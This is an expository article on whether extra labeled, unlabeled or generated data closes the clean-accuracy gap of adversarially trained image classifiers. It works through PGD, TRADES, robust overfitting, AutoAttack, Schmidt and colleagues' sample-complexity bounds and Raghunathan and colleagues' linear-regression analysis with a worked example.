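# Whether more labeled, unlabeled or generated data closes the accuracy gap of adversarial training

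## What the accuracy gap is and how it is measured

Adversarial training trains image classifiers to withstand small changes to an image that are designed to fool them. Classifiers trained this way usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than conventionally trained ones. The accuracy gap is this difference, in percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs that researchers usually test on, the gap was about eight points when the method first worked. Researchers disagree about whether a larger training set would remove it.

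### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a classifier misclassifies it but a person notices nothing wrong. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of research on training data and robustness, gives the example of a stop sign that a car's vision system reads as a "max speed" sign.

The problem only makes sense if the attacker's changes are limited, since an attacker could otherwise replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The limit is the perturbation budget, ε. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and its usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest absolute change it makes to any one value, so the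 budget limits how much each value can change but not how many values can change.

Perturbations of this size are supposed to leave the true label unchanged. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) calls a perturbation δ "consistent" if it meets this condition, written as P(y | x + δ) = P(y | x). Much of the argument about data depends on this assumption.

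A classifier has two accuracy scores. Clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unmodified test images that it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attacker makes the most damaging change the attack budget allows. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

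### The training objective

Standard training adjusts a network's weights θ to make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's prediction for image x moves away from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

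The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the attacked images instead of the originals. Because the network changes at every training step, the attack must be recomputed each time.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point within the budget, computes how the loss responds to each pixel value, and moves every value a small fixed distance in whichever direction raises the loss. If a value has strayed outside the budget, the attack pulls it back to the edge. In symbols, with step size α and with Π standing for the pulling back,

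$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)$$

On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven such steps of size 2/255. The repeated gradient computations typically make adversarial training more than ten times slower than standard training.

Their experiment produced the first well-known measurement of the gap. A wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training, a gap of 7.9 points with the same network and training images. The adversarially trained network still classified 45.8% of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack. Networks with little capacity could fail under adversarial training and predict a single class for every image, even when standard training made them accurate.

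### TRADES and its weight

Most later work on extra data uses a variant of this objective. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from an identity. An image counts as a robust error either because the network already gets the unmodified image wrong, or because the network gets it right but a decision boundary runs close enough for an attacker to push the image across. So robust error equals clean error plus what they call boundary error. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each part:

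$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x'))\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the network's prediction. The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right-hand term, weighted by β (written 1/λ in the original), penalises any change in the prediction when the attacker moves x to x′. This penalty compares the network's predictions on x and x′, so it doesn't use the label y. Zhang and colleagues immediately pointed out that unlabeled images could therefore help estimate the penalty.

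When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight β from 0.1 to 5 on a small network, ResNet-18, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.31% to 81.72%, while robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%. The same change on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. One method on one dataset can thus produce gaps that differ by almost ten points, and lowering β shrinks the gap but also reduces robustness. A smaller gap is evidence of progress only if robust accuracy has held steady or risen.

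### Robust overfitting

In standard deep learning, practitioners train for as long as they can because accuracy on test images tends to keep improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images instead peaks and then declines. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They named this robust overfitting and also found it on three other image datasets.

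Stopping training early recovers the peak robust accuracy. It also erased much of the apparent progress in the field, since plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the robust accuracy reported for TRADES. Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies for overfitting, and only semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabeled images, beat early stopping, though only at some points in training. Robust overfitting is one reason to think that 50,000 images are too few for adversarial training.

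### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Measuring clean accuracy only requires counting the images a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is harder to measure, because a model that classifies an image correctly under one attack may misclassify it under a stronger one. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and for years many published figures were far too high.

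Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD. Its step size is fixed, and a poor choice makes the attack stall. Its usual loss also fails against very confident networks, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. In one published defence, almost every gradient entry was rounded to zero. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant, which does not change its decisions, made the attack work again.

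Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence with no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that rescaling does not affect. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack uses no gradients and only queries the network. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of the models.

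Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on this test. They rerun the evaluation themselves, fix the budget at 8/255 for the ℓ∞ ranking on CIFAR-10, and exclude designs that mainly obstruct attacks, such as classifiers with random components. The figures below come from RobustBench as of 2 April 2026. WRN-28-10 means a wide residual network 28 layers deep and ten times the original width, and the other names follow the same pattern.

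| Training on CIFAR-10 | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, Zhang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial with early stopping, Rice and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |

The standard model classifies nearly 95% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The adversarially trained entries are early baselines from 2017 to 2020. The best model on the same list, trained with 300 million generated images, now has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Plain adversarial training on the original 50,000 images has improved much less. *ExGrad* (October 2026), which proposes a new training method, reports 85.74% clean and 51.84% robust accuracy for plain adversarial training on WRN-34-10.

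Croce and colleagues mark leaderboard entries that use extra data, because such data give a clear advantage in both accuracies. The mark does not cover generated images, so the top entry, which uses 300 million of them, counts as having no extra data.

### Which standard model to compare with

Measuring the accuracy gap requires a second model for comparison, which papers on robustness seldom include. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures the gap for all 98 CIFAR-10 models then on the ℓ∞ leaderboard. On average, their accuracy is 12.01 points below that of the best standard classifier on record, which reaches 99.50%, and 7.59 points below that of a standard model with the same or a similar architecture. More than a third of the larger gap therefore comes from comparing older or smaller networks with the strongest classifier available.

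The smaller figure is more useful, but it is rough. Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published papers and code repositories without retraining any models. Only 41 of the 98 models had an exact match, and their mean gap is 7.92 points. For the others, he substituted a related network. About a quarter of the 98 also used extra training data, and Bunzel asks, but does not settle, whether the standard model should then have it too.

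To measure how much extra data closes the gap, the standard classifier should be trained on that data too. Extra images may well improve both models, and if each gains three points, the gap stays the same. The like-for-like gap is the difference in accuracy between a standard and an adversarially trained model with the same architecture and the same extra data. Mądry and colleagues' 7.9 points is a like-for-like gap without extra data, but few of the figures that papers quote for models with extra data are like-for-like.

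### Robust accuracy's need for data, and the clean accuracy lost

The claim that bears on the accuracy gap is that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because data are scarce, so more data would restore it. Much of the theory concerns a different claim, that good robust accuracy takes many more training examples than good clean accuracy does. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for a simple model of data, whatever the training algorithm or type of network, and Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern across the literature they surveyed.

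Robust accuracy can rise with little change in the accuracy gap. On the leaderboard, a WRN-28-10 trained with one million generated images has 87.33% clean and 60.73% robust accuracy. That is almost 17 points more robust accuracy than the Mądry entry in the table, but only 0.2 points more clean accuracy. The training recipes also differ, so the improvement is not all due to the extra data, but a result like this could be reported as extra data improving robustness while leaving the accuracy gap unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' identity, extra data can lower boundary error, clean error or both, but only a fall in clean error narrows the gap. Raghunathan and colleagues noted in 2020 that earlier experiments with unlabeled images had evaluated only the gains in robustness.

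### Three kinds of extra data and two views of the gap

The simplest addition is more labeled images from the same source, but these are expensive because people have to check the labels. Unlabeled images are cheaper. In robust self-training, researchers train a standard model on the labeled data, use it to label the unlabeled images (pseudo-labels), and then run adversarial training on both sets together. The newest option is to add images sampled from a generative model. This is now usually a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture over many small steps. There is no fixed limit on the number of generated images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses sets of 1, 20 and 50 million for CIFAR-10, the smallest of which is 20 times the size of the original training set.

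Whether more data of any kind can close the gap depends on what causes it. On one view, the cause is finite data. Raghunathan and colleagues argue that if perturbations are too small for a person to notice, then people are accurate and robust classifiers, so such a classifier exists, and that modern networks are flexible enough to represent one. They also found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the labeled training set grows. On the other view, some of the gap would remain even with unlimited data, either because no classifier can be right about both clean and perturbed images or because the networks in use cannot represent one that is. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which no classifier can do both. A line is cut into bands of width ε with alternating labels. The classifier that is perfect on clean points fails on every attacked one, and the most robust classifier gives the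 same answer everywhere and is wrong half the time. An attacker in that example can move a point to where its true label is different, so the perturbations are not consistent. Defenders of the finite-data view reply that image perturbations of 8/255 do not change the true label. If finite data is the only cause, the like-for-like gap should approach zero as the training set grows; otherwise it should level off above zero.

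## The view that robust learning needs many more labeled examples

The best-known argument that robust classifiers need more data is a theorem by Schmidt and colleagues, motivated by their own experiments. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, while its clean accuracy was about 87%. On MNIST, the same procedure reached around 90% robust accuracy, with little difference between training and test images. The CIFAR-10 network had enough capacity to fit the attacked training images, so Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the training set was too small. To test this, they built a setting simple enough to calculate how many examples are needed for low clean error and for low robust error.

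### The Gaussian model

The model has two equally common classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1. An input x is a list of d numbers, which play the role of an image's pixel values. A vector θ*, unknown to the learner, is the centre of the +1 class, and −θ* is the centre of the other. To produce an example, the model picks a label at random and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the matching centre:

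$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g, \qquad g \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The parameter σ sets the amount of noise in each coordinate. Since θ* has length √d, a typical coordinate of the centre is about 1 in size, while σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, the noise in a coordinate can therefore be much larger than the signal, so a classifier has to combine many coordinates.

One labeled example (x, y) is enough to classify clean inputs accurately. Multiplying the example by its label gives w = yx, which is θ* plus noise. The classifier labels a new input x′ by the sign of ⟨w, x′⟩, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The signal contributes about 1 per coordinate toward the correct label, for a total of d. The noise in w also multiplies the noise in x′, but these products have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving about σ²√d. If σ is a small enough multiple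 of d^(1/4), the signal outweighs the noise, and the classifier errs on at most 1% of clean inputs with high probability.

An ℓ∞ attacker shifts every coordinate by ε in whichever direction hurts the correct class, so the changes add up instead of canceling. The total damage is ε times the sum of the absolute values in w. After a single example, those values are mostly noise of size about σ, so the damage is about εσd, which exceeds the signal d once ε is larger than about 1/σ. Averaging yx over n examples shrinks the noise in w to σ/√n and the damage to about εσd/√n. The signal then exceeds the damage only if n is greater than roughly ε²σ². Since σ² can be of order √d, the required n can be of order ε²√d.

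### The two bounds

Schmidt and colleagues proved a theorem based on this reasoning. For ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, the averaging classifier has at most 1% robust error with high probability once n is at least a constant times ε²√d. For smaller ε, one example is still enough.

They also proved that no other method can do much better. If n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than giving the same answer for every input. Together, the two results confine the number of examples n that robust learning requires to a narrow range:

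$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

The constants c and c′ do not depend on d or ε. Doubling the attacker's budget ε quadruples the number of examples robust learning needs. For a fixed ε, robust learning needs about √d times as many examples as clean learning.

The lower bound holds for every algorithm because the proof treats an algorithm as any function that takes n examples and returns a classifier, with no limit on computing time. The proof also draws θ* at random from a standard Gaussian, so an algorithm cannot have the right answer built in. The argument then has four steps.

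1. Given the n examples, probability theory fixes what anyone can infer about θ*. The best estimate is the average of the yx values, shrunk toward zero by the factor n/(σ² + n).
2. To anyone who has only those examples, new inputs from the +1 class form a Gaussian cloud around this estimate. Inputs from the −1 class form an identical cloud around its negative.
3. Suppose no coordinate of the estimate is larger than ε. The attacker can then subtract the estimate from every +1 input and add it to every −1 input, which moves both clouds to the same place. The classifier now receives the same distribution of inputs from both classes, so on average it is wrong half the time.
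4. A typical coordinate of the estimate has size √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such coordinates is bigger by a factor of order √(log d). With few examples, even the largest stays below ε.

The attacker in this proof needs only the training examples, and one shift per class works against every classifier trained on them. A robust classifier still exists, since averaging enough examples finds one. The learner lacks information about θ*, so neither a larger network nor a better training method would help.

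### What the scaling implies for images

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3,072 and √d is about 55. A standard ImageNet crop of 224 × 224 pixels has d = 150,528, and √d is about 388. The ImageNet crop has 49 times as many values, but the theorem's requirement grows only sevenfold.

These numbers describe growth and do not predict how many photographs a classifier needs. The appendix to Schmidt and colleagues' paper gives explicit constants for the model. With ε = ¼ and low enough noise, 64ε²√d examples suffice, which is about 222 at CIFAR-10's size and 1,552 at ImageNet's. The lower bound applies up to ε²σ²/(8 log d) examples. Even with σ at the full d^(1/4), that is about 0.05 of an example at CIFAR-10's size and 0.25 at ImageNet's, so the bound rules out nothing at these dimensions and becomes informative only when d is very large.

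CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, far more than 222, so it would have enough if its images followed the Gaussian model with these constants. But real images differ from the model in ways that could raise or lower the requirement, and the constants that would apply to them are unknown. Schmidt and colleagues give two reasons the bound might not hold for real images. The noise could be much smaller than the model allows, or an algorithm could work well for the particular θ* that describes real images while failing for most others. The second possibility would require prior knowledge of the kind that convolutional layers already supply in part.

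### A distribution where thresholding removes the extra cost

The need for extra data also depends on the shape of the distribution. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, the Bernoulli model, every coordinate of an input is either +1 or −1, much as most pixels in an MNIST digit are nearly black or nearly white. The class centre θ* is also a list of +1s and −1s. Each coordinate of an input matches the corresponding coordinate of yθ* with probability ½ + τ and has the opposite sign otherwise, so when τ is small, each coordinate gives little information about the label y.

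Clean learning is as easy in this model as in the Gaussian model. When τ is at least of order d^(−1/4), training on one example gives at most 1% clean error. For d = 3,072, the paper's formula requires a τ of about 0.17, which means each coordinate needs to match its class only about two times in three.

Linear classifiers, which take a weighted sum of the raw inputs, again need many examples to be robust, on the order of ε²d / log d. Because the relevant budgets are about as small as τ, this comes to √d / log d, much as before. Above a budget of 3τ, no linear classifier gets its robust error below one sixth, however many examples it has.

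Adding a small nonlinear step before the classifier removes the problem. The step rounds each coordinate to +1 if it is zero or positive and to −1 if it is negative. An attacker with any budget ε below 1 cannot push a coordinate past zero, so rounding restores the original input exactly. The classifier trained on one example then has at most 1% robust error.

The two models are equally easy for clean learning, but the number of examples they need for robust learning differs by a factor of about √d, so clean accuracy alone is not enough to predict how much data robustness requires. Xiong and colleagues caution that most of the formal results they surveyed rest on simple synthetic distributions like these, with assumptions that real datasets do not meet.

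### Later results for Gaussian data

The √d figure also applies only to one particular range of noise and attack budget. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach on two Gaussian classes with any shared covariance. The best attack shifts the two classes toward each other by a fixed amount, and the best defence is a linear classifier. The paper also recovers the earlier sample-complexity result as a special case.

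Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, measured the difficulty with one number, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r, which is the distance between the class centres after the attacker's best shift, in units of the noise. The lowest possible robust error is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds r/2.

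The ordinary signal-to-noise ratio ignores the attacker, so it is a poor guide to how hard robust classification is. Suppose two problems both have noise of size 1 and class centres 6 units from the origin, but one spreads the 6 units evenly over all d coordinates and the other puts them in a single coordinate. Without an attacker, the two are equally easy to classify. An attacker who can shift each coordinate by up to ε = 6/√d can remove the evenly spread signal completely, so no classifier beats guessing. When d is large, the same attacker barely weakens the signal in the single coordinate.

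Dan and colleagues then bounded the excess robust error, meaning how far a trained classifier falls short of the best possible one. With n examples it is of order

$$e^{-r^2/8}\,\frac{d}{n}$$

up to lower-order terms in r, and no method can improve on this rate. Ordinary classification follows the same formula with the ordinary ratio in place of r. In this setting, then, the extra cost of robustness comes from the attacker reducing the signal. For attackers limited by Euclidean distance, the penalty ranges from a constant factor, when the budget is small, to a factor exponential in d when both the budget and the distance between the classes are large.

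They also found that, as examples accumulate, the averaging classifier behind the √d upper bound converges to the classifier that is best on clean inputs, which in general is not the most robust one. In their 50-dimensional simulation, the averaging classifier's excess robust error levelled off above zero, whereas their method continued to improve with more data. Averaging does well in the low-noise range that Schmidt and colleagues chose, but outside that range more examples cannot eliminate its excess error.

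### Varying the training set on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN

To test whether real images show the same pattern, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of three datasets. The third, SVHN, has more than 600,000 training photographs of house numbers, so it best shows what happens when data are plentiful. Each subset had balanced classes and contained all the smaller subsets. They trained with several perturbation budgets, including zero, and tested every network against a 20-step PGD attack at several budgets. For each training-set size and test budget, they plotted the best result from any training budget or network size, to measure the dataset rather than a particular network.

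On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching it without an attack. The SVHN curves are the most informative, because clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy reached its maximum. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret, because no method at the time exceeded 50% accuracy even against a mild attack, and the dataset is too small to show where robust accuracy would level off.

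They also tested the prediction about thresholding by replacing the first layer of the MNIST network with two fixed filters that set low pixel values to zero, so that a slightly brightened black pixel becomes black again. The network then needed far fewer images to become robust. With no other change to the architecture or training method, it came close to the best published robustness at ε = 0.1, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as expected for colour photographs full of intermediate values. The theory correctly predicted which dataset would benefit, which is better evidence for it than the general finding that more data helps.

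Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) later measured the value of extra labels on CIFAR-10 more directly in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* Adversarial training on 4,000 labeled images reached 32.5% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, and adding labels for up to 32,000 more images raised it to 55.5%. They also proved that in the Gaussian model the additional examples need no labels if the learner starts with one labeled example.

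### Labels from a different dataset

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, supplemented CIFAR-10's training set with labeled images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and shrank them to CIFAR-10's resolution. They ran adversarial training on ImageNet, then continued it on CIFAR-10 for five passes through the data at a low learning rate. They did the same for CIFAR-100, which has as many images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The table shows robust accuracy, again under a 20-step PGD attack.

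| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.0% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Adversarial, with ImageNet pre-training | 87.1% | 57.4% | 59.2% | 33.5% |

Pre-training raised robust accuracy by 11.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.2 on CIFAR-100. The gain did not depend on ImageNet containing the same kinds of objects. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 and repeated the comparison on a smaller network, robust accuracy fell by only about one point. They had to pre-train against attacks that aim for any wrong answer, because pre-training without attacks, or with attacks that aim at a chosen wrong class, gave little robustness.

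This result supports the idea that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was limited by a lack of data. But it also qualifies the theorem, because Schmidt and colleagues counted examples from the same distribution as the test set, and here images from a different distribution supplied some of the missing data.

The 11.6-point difference may overstate how much the extra data helped. The comparison model trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes, long enough to cause robust overfitting, while the pre-trained model needed only five. Early stopping might therefore have closed part of the gap without any extra images. Both robust accuracies are also probably somewhat too high, because they were measured with PGD rather than AutoAttack.

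### Robust accuracy and the missing clean accuracy

Clean accuracy hardly changed in the same experiment. The gap to the standard model went from 8.7 to 8.9 points on CIFAR-10 and from 21.9 to 21.8 on CIFAR-100. The comparison is uneven because the standard models had no ImageNet pre-training.

The theorem's Gaussian model has no accuracy gap to close, because the same averaging classifier reaches 1% clean error after one example and 1% robust error after about √d examples. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training does lower clean accuracy, and the theorem does not explain that loss.

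The subset experiments show that robustness takes more data, but they too leave open whether one adversarially trained network regains its lost clean accuracy as the data grow. The best clean accuracy usually came from a network with standard training, and the best robust accuracy almost always came from the network trained with the largest perturbation budget. A plot of the two best results against training-set size therefore compares different networks.

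A shortage of data could still be the cause of the lost clean accuracy, but showing this takes a separate argument about what adversarial training does to a classifier when examples are few. More examples also don't always help. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved that, in a Gaussian model with a linear loss, more examples can widen the gap in clean test loss between the robust and the standard classifier.

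## The view that adversarial training loses clean accuracy because data are finite

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) proposed that adversarial training loses clean accuracy because it makes a model fit more complicated patterns around its training examples. They argued that when examples are few, the more complicated model does worse on new ones. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a theorem about linear regression based on this idea. Both papers are about clean accuracy, unlike Schmidt and colleagues' theorem.

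### Why correctly labeled perturbations should help

If perturbations are consistent, adversarial training in effect gives the network extra images with correct labels. Each image rules out some wrong classifiers but never the true one, so the network should end up closer to the truth.

On CIFAR-10 the opposite happens, and a lack of capacity does not explain it. The wide network in which Mądry and colleagues found a 7.9-point gap classified every clean training image correctly after either standard or adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues inferred that the accuracy loss arises in generalizing from training images to new ones.

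Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, standard and adversarial training have the same best solution if perturbations are consistent and the model can represent f*, the best possible predictor on clean inputs. A consistent perturbation leaves the distribution of labels unchanged, so f* gives the same answer for an input and all its perturbed copies, and an attacker cannot raise its loss. Any other predictor has a loss under attack at least as high as its clean loss, which is at least as high as the clean loss of f*. So f* minimizes both objectives. Under these assumptions, a gap can only come from finite data or from an optimizer that fails to find the minimum. To rule out the optimizer, they built an example with a convex loss, where training cannot get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum.

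### The staircase example

In this example, the model predicts a number y from a single number x. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a small share lie a distance ε to either side of one. The true function rounds x to the nearest whole number, so its graph is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. A perturbation moves x by ε, which keeps it on the same step, so the right answer doesn't change.

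The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces joined end to end. Training penalizes curvature, so among curves that fit the data equally well, it picks the one that bends least. The spline can match the staircase exactly at every possible input.

The data for standard training are mostly points such as (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Standard training fits a straight line through them because a line has no curvature. The line is right at every whole number, including those missing from the training set, and wrong only at the rare inputs in between.

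Adversarial training also requires the curve to equal 2 at x = 2 − ε and x = 2 + ε, so the curve has to flatten around each whole number and climb in between. Past the last training example, the curve that bends least continues in the direction it had there, which adversarial training has made roughly flat. If the training examples stop at x = 4, a curve that continues flat predicts 4 at x = 9, where the straight line correctly predicts 9.

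Simulations by Raghunathan and colleagues showed the expected pattern. They made the first five steps far more common than the rest and chose the best curvature penalty separately for each method and sample size. With 40 examples, adversarial training produced a staircase that generalized poorly and had higher clean error than the standard curve. With 25,000 examples, the training set contained every whole number, and the adversarially trained curve had lower clean error because it had also learned the steps. When examples were few, training on random perturbations instead of the worst ones also raised clean error, so the increase in error does not depend on having an attacker.

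The loss can be very large. Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analyzed a version in which the number of steps s grows in proportion to the number of examples. As s grows, the standard curve's clean error falls toward zero, and the ratio of the other curve's clean error to the standard curve's grows at least as fast as s².

The example depends on the robust function being more complicated than the one standard training finds. When Raghunathan and colleagues set the height of the steps to zero, the true function became a flat line. Fitting the perturbations then helped average out noise in the labels, and adversarial training had lower clean error than standard training at every sample size.

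On MNIST, as with the flat line, the adversarially trained network had lower clean error than the standard one, and its advantage was largest with few training images. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had found that adversarial training can help at some training-set sizes but generally reduces clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the loss that Tsipras and colleagues reported on MNIST to adversarial training that had not converged. The loss disappeared with a different weight initialization.

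### The theorem for linear regression

The 2020 theorem concerns linear regression without noise. Each label is y = xᵀθ*, the sum of the input's coordinates, each multiplied by an unknown weight in θ*. There are fewer training examples than weights, so many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and the method picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length. This rule stands in for whatever makes a large neural network settle on one of the many solutions that fit its training set.

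Raghunathan and colleagues compared two such estimators. The standard estimator fits only the training examples. The augmented estimator also fits some extra points, such as perturbed copies of the training examples, with exactly correct answers. Clean error here is the average squared error on unmodified inputs, which for an estimate θ̂ equals

$$L(\hat\theta) = (\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top\, \Sigma\, (\hat\theta - \theta^*), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$$

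The population covariance matrix Σ describes how much inputs vary in each direction. A wrong weight increases prediction error more in directions where inputs vary more.

Training examples say nothing about θ* in directions at right angles to all of them. In those directions the shortest solution has weight zero, so the standard estimator misses exactly the part of θ* that lies there. This missing part splits into two pieces:

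- v is the piece that the extra points reveal. Formally, v = Π⊥std Πaug θ*, where Πaug projects onto the span of all training and extra points, and Π⊥std projects onto the directions at right angles to the training points.
- w is the piece that stays hidden even with the extra points, w = Π⊥aug θ*, where Π⊥aug projects onto the directions at right angles to all the points.

The standard estimator misses v + w, and the augmented estimator misses only w. Their clean errors are therefore (v + w)ᵀΣ(v + w) and wᵀΣw, and subtracting one from the other gives Theorem 1:

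$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) - L(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}) = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\, w^\top \Sigma v$$

A positive result means that the extra points lowered clean error. The term vᵀΣv, which measures the benefit of learning v, is an average of squares, so it cannot be negative. The term 2wᵀΣv can be negative. It need not be zero even though v and w are at right angles, because Σ weights some directions more than others.

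When the cross term is negative, the prediction errors that v and w cause in the standard estimator tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel. Learning v removes its errors, so they no longer offset those from w. If the lost cancellation exceeds vᵀΣv, clean error rises even though every extra label is correct.

### A worked example in three dimensions

Let θ* = (1, 0, 1), so the right answer is the sum of the first and third coordinates. The only training point is (0, 0, 1), with answer 1. The extra point, (1, 1, 0), also has answer 1, so it is a consistent perturbation of the training point, though a large one. Let Σ be diagonal, with 1 and 5 as its first two entries. The third entry can be anything, because both estimators get the third weight right.

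1. The training point forces the standard estimator's third weight to be 1 and says nothing about the other two. The shortest solution sets them to zero, giving (0, 0, 1).
2. This differs from θ* by 1 in the first weight only. Its clean error is 1 × 1² + 5 × 0² = 1.0.
3. The augmented estimator must also make its first two weights add up to 1. The shortest way to do this is to split the total evenly, giving (½, ½, 1).
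4. This differs from θ* by ½ in each of the first two weights. Its clean error is 1 × ¼ + 5 × ¼ = 1.5.

Theorem 1 gives the same difference. The extra point determines v = (½, ½, 0) and leaves w = (½, −½, 0) undetermined. Then vᵀΣv = ¼ + 5/4 = 1.5 and wᵀΣv = ¼ − 5/4 = −1, so the right-hand side is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, equal to 1.0 − 1.5.

The extra point fixed the sum of the two weights but not how to divide it. The augmented estimator split the sum evenly, which halved the error in the first weight but introduced an error in the second, where errors count five times as much. If they counted three times as much, the two estimators would tie, and below three the extra point would help. The augmented estimator is still more robust, since it correctly predicts 1 at the perturbed point (1, 1, 0), where the standard estimator predicts 0.

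One more training example can reverse the result. Suppose the training set also contains (0, 1, 0), whose answer is 0. The standard estimator is still (0, 0, 1), with a clean error of 1.0. For the augmented estimator, the data now determine that the second weight is 0 and that the first two add up to 1, so it recovers θ* exactly and its clean error is 0. The point added by augmentation raised clean error before only because there was too little other data to determine how to divide that sum between the two weights.

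### When extra points are safe

Raghunathan and colleagues derive three conditions, each of which is enough to guarantee that fitting the extra points does not raise clean error.

If Σ is the identity matrix, an error of a given size adds the same amount to the test error in every direction. The cross term becomes 2wᵀv, which is zero because v and w are at right angles. In the worked example, replacing the 5 with a 1 leaves the standard estimator's error at 1.0 and lowers the augmented estimator's to 0.5.

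If the training and extra points together span the whole space, nothing stays hidden. Then w is zero and the augmented estimator equals θ*.

A single extra point is also safe if it is an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that Σ scales without turning. In the example, (1, 0, 0) is an eigenvector, and fitting it determines the first weight. The harmful point (1, 1, 0) is not an eigenvector, because it combines a direction that Σ multiplies by 1 with one that Σ multiplies by 5.

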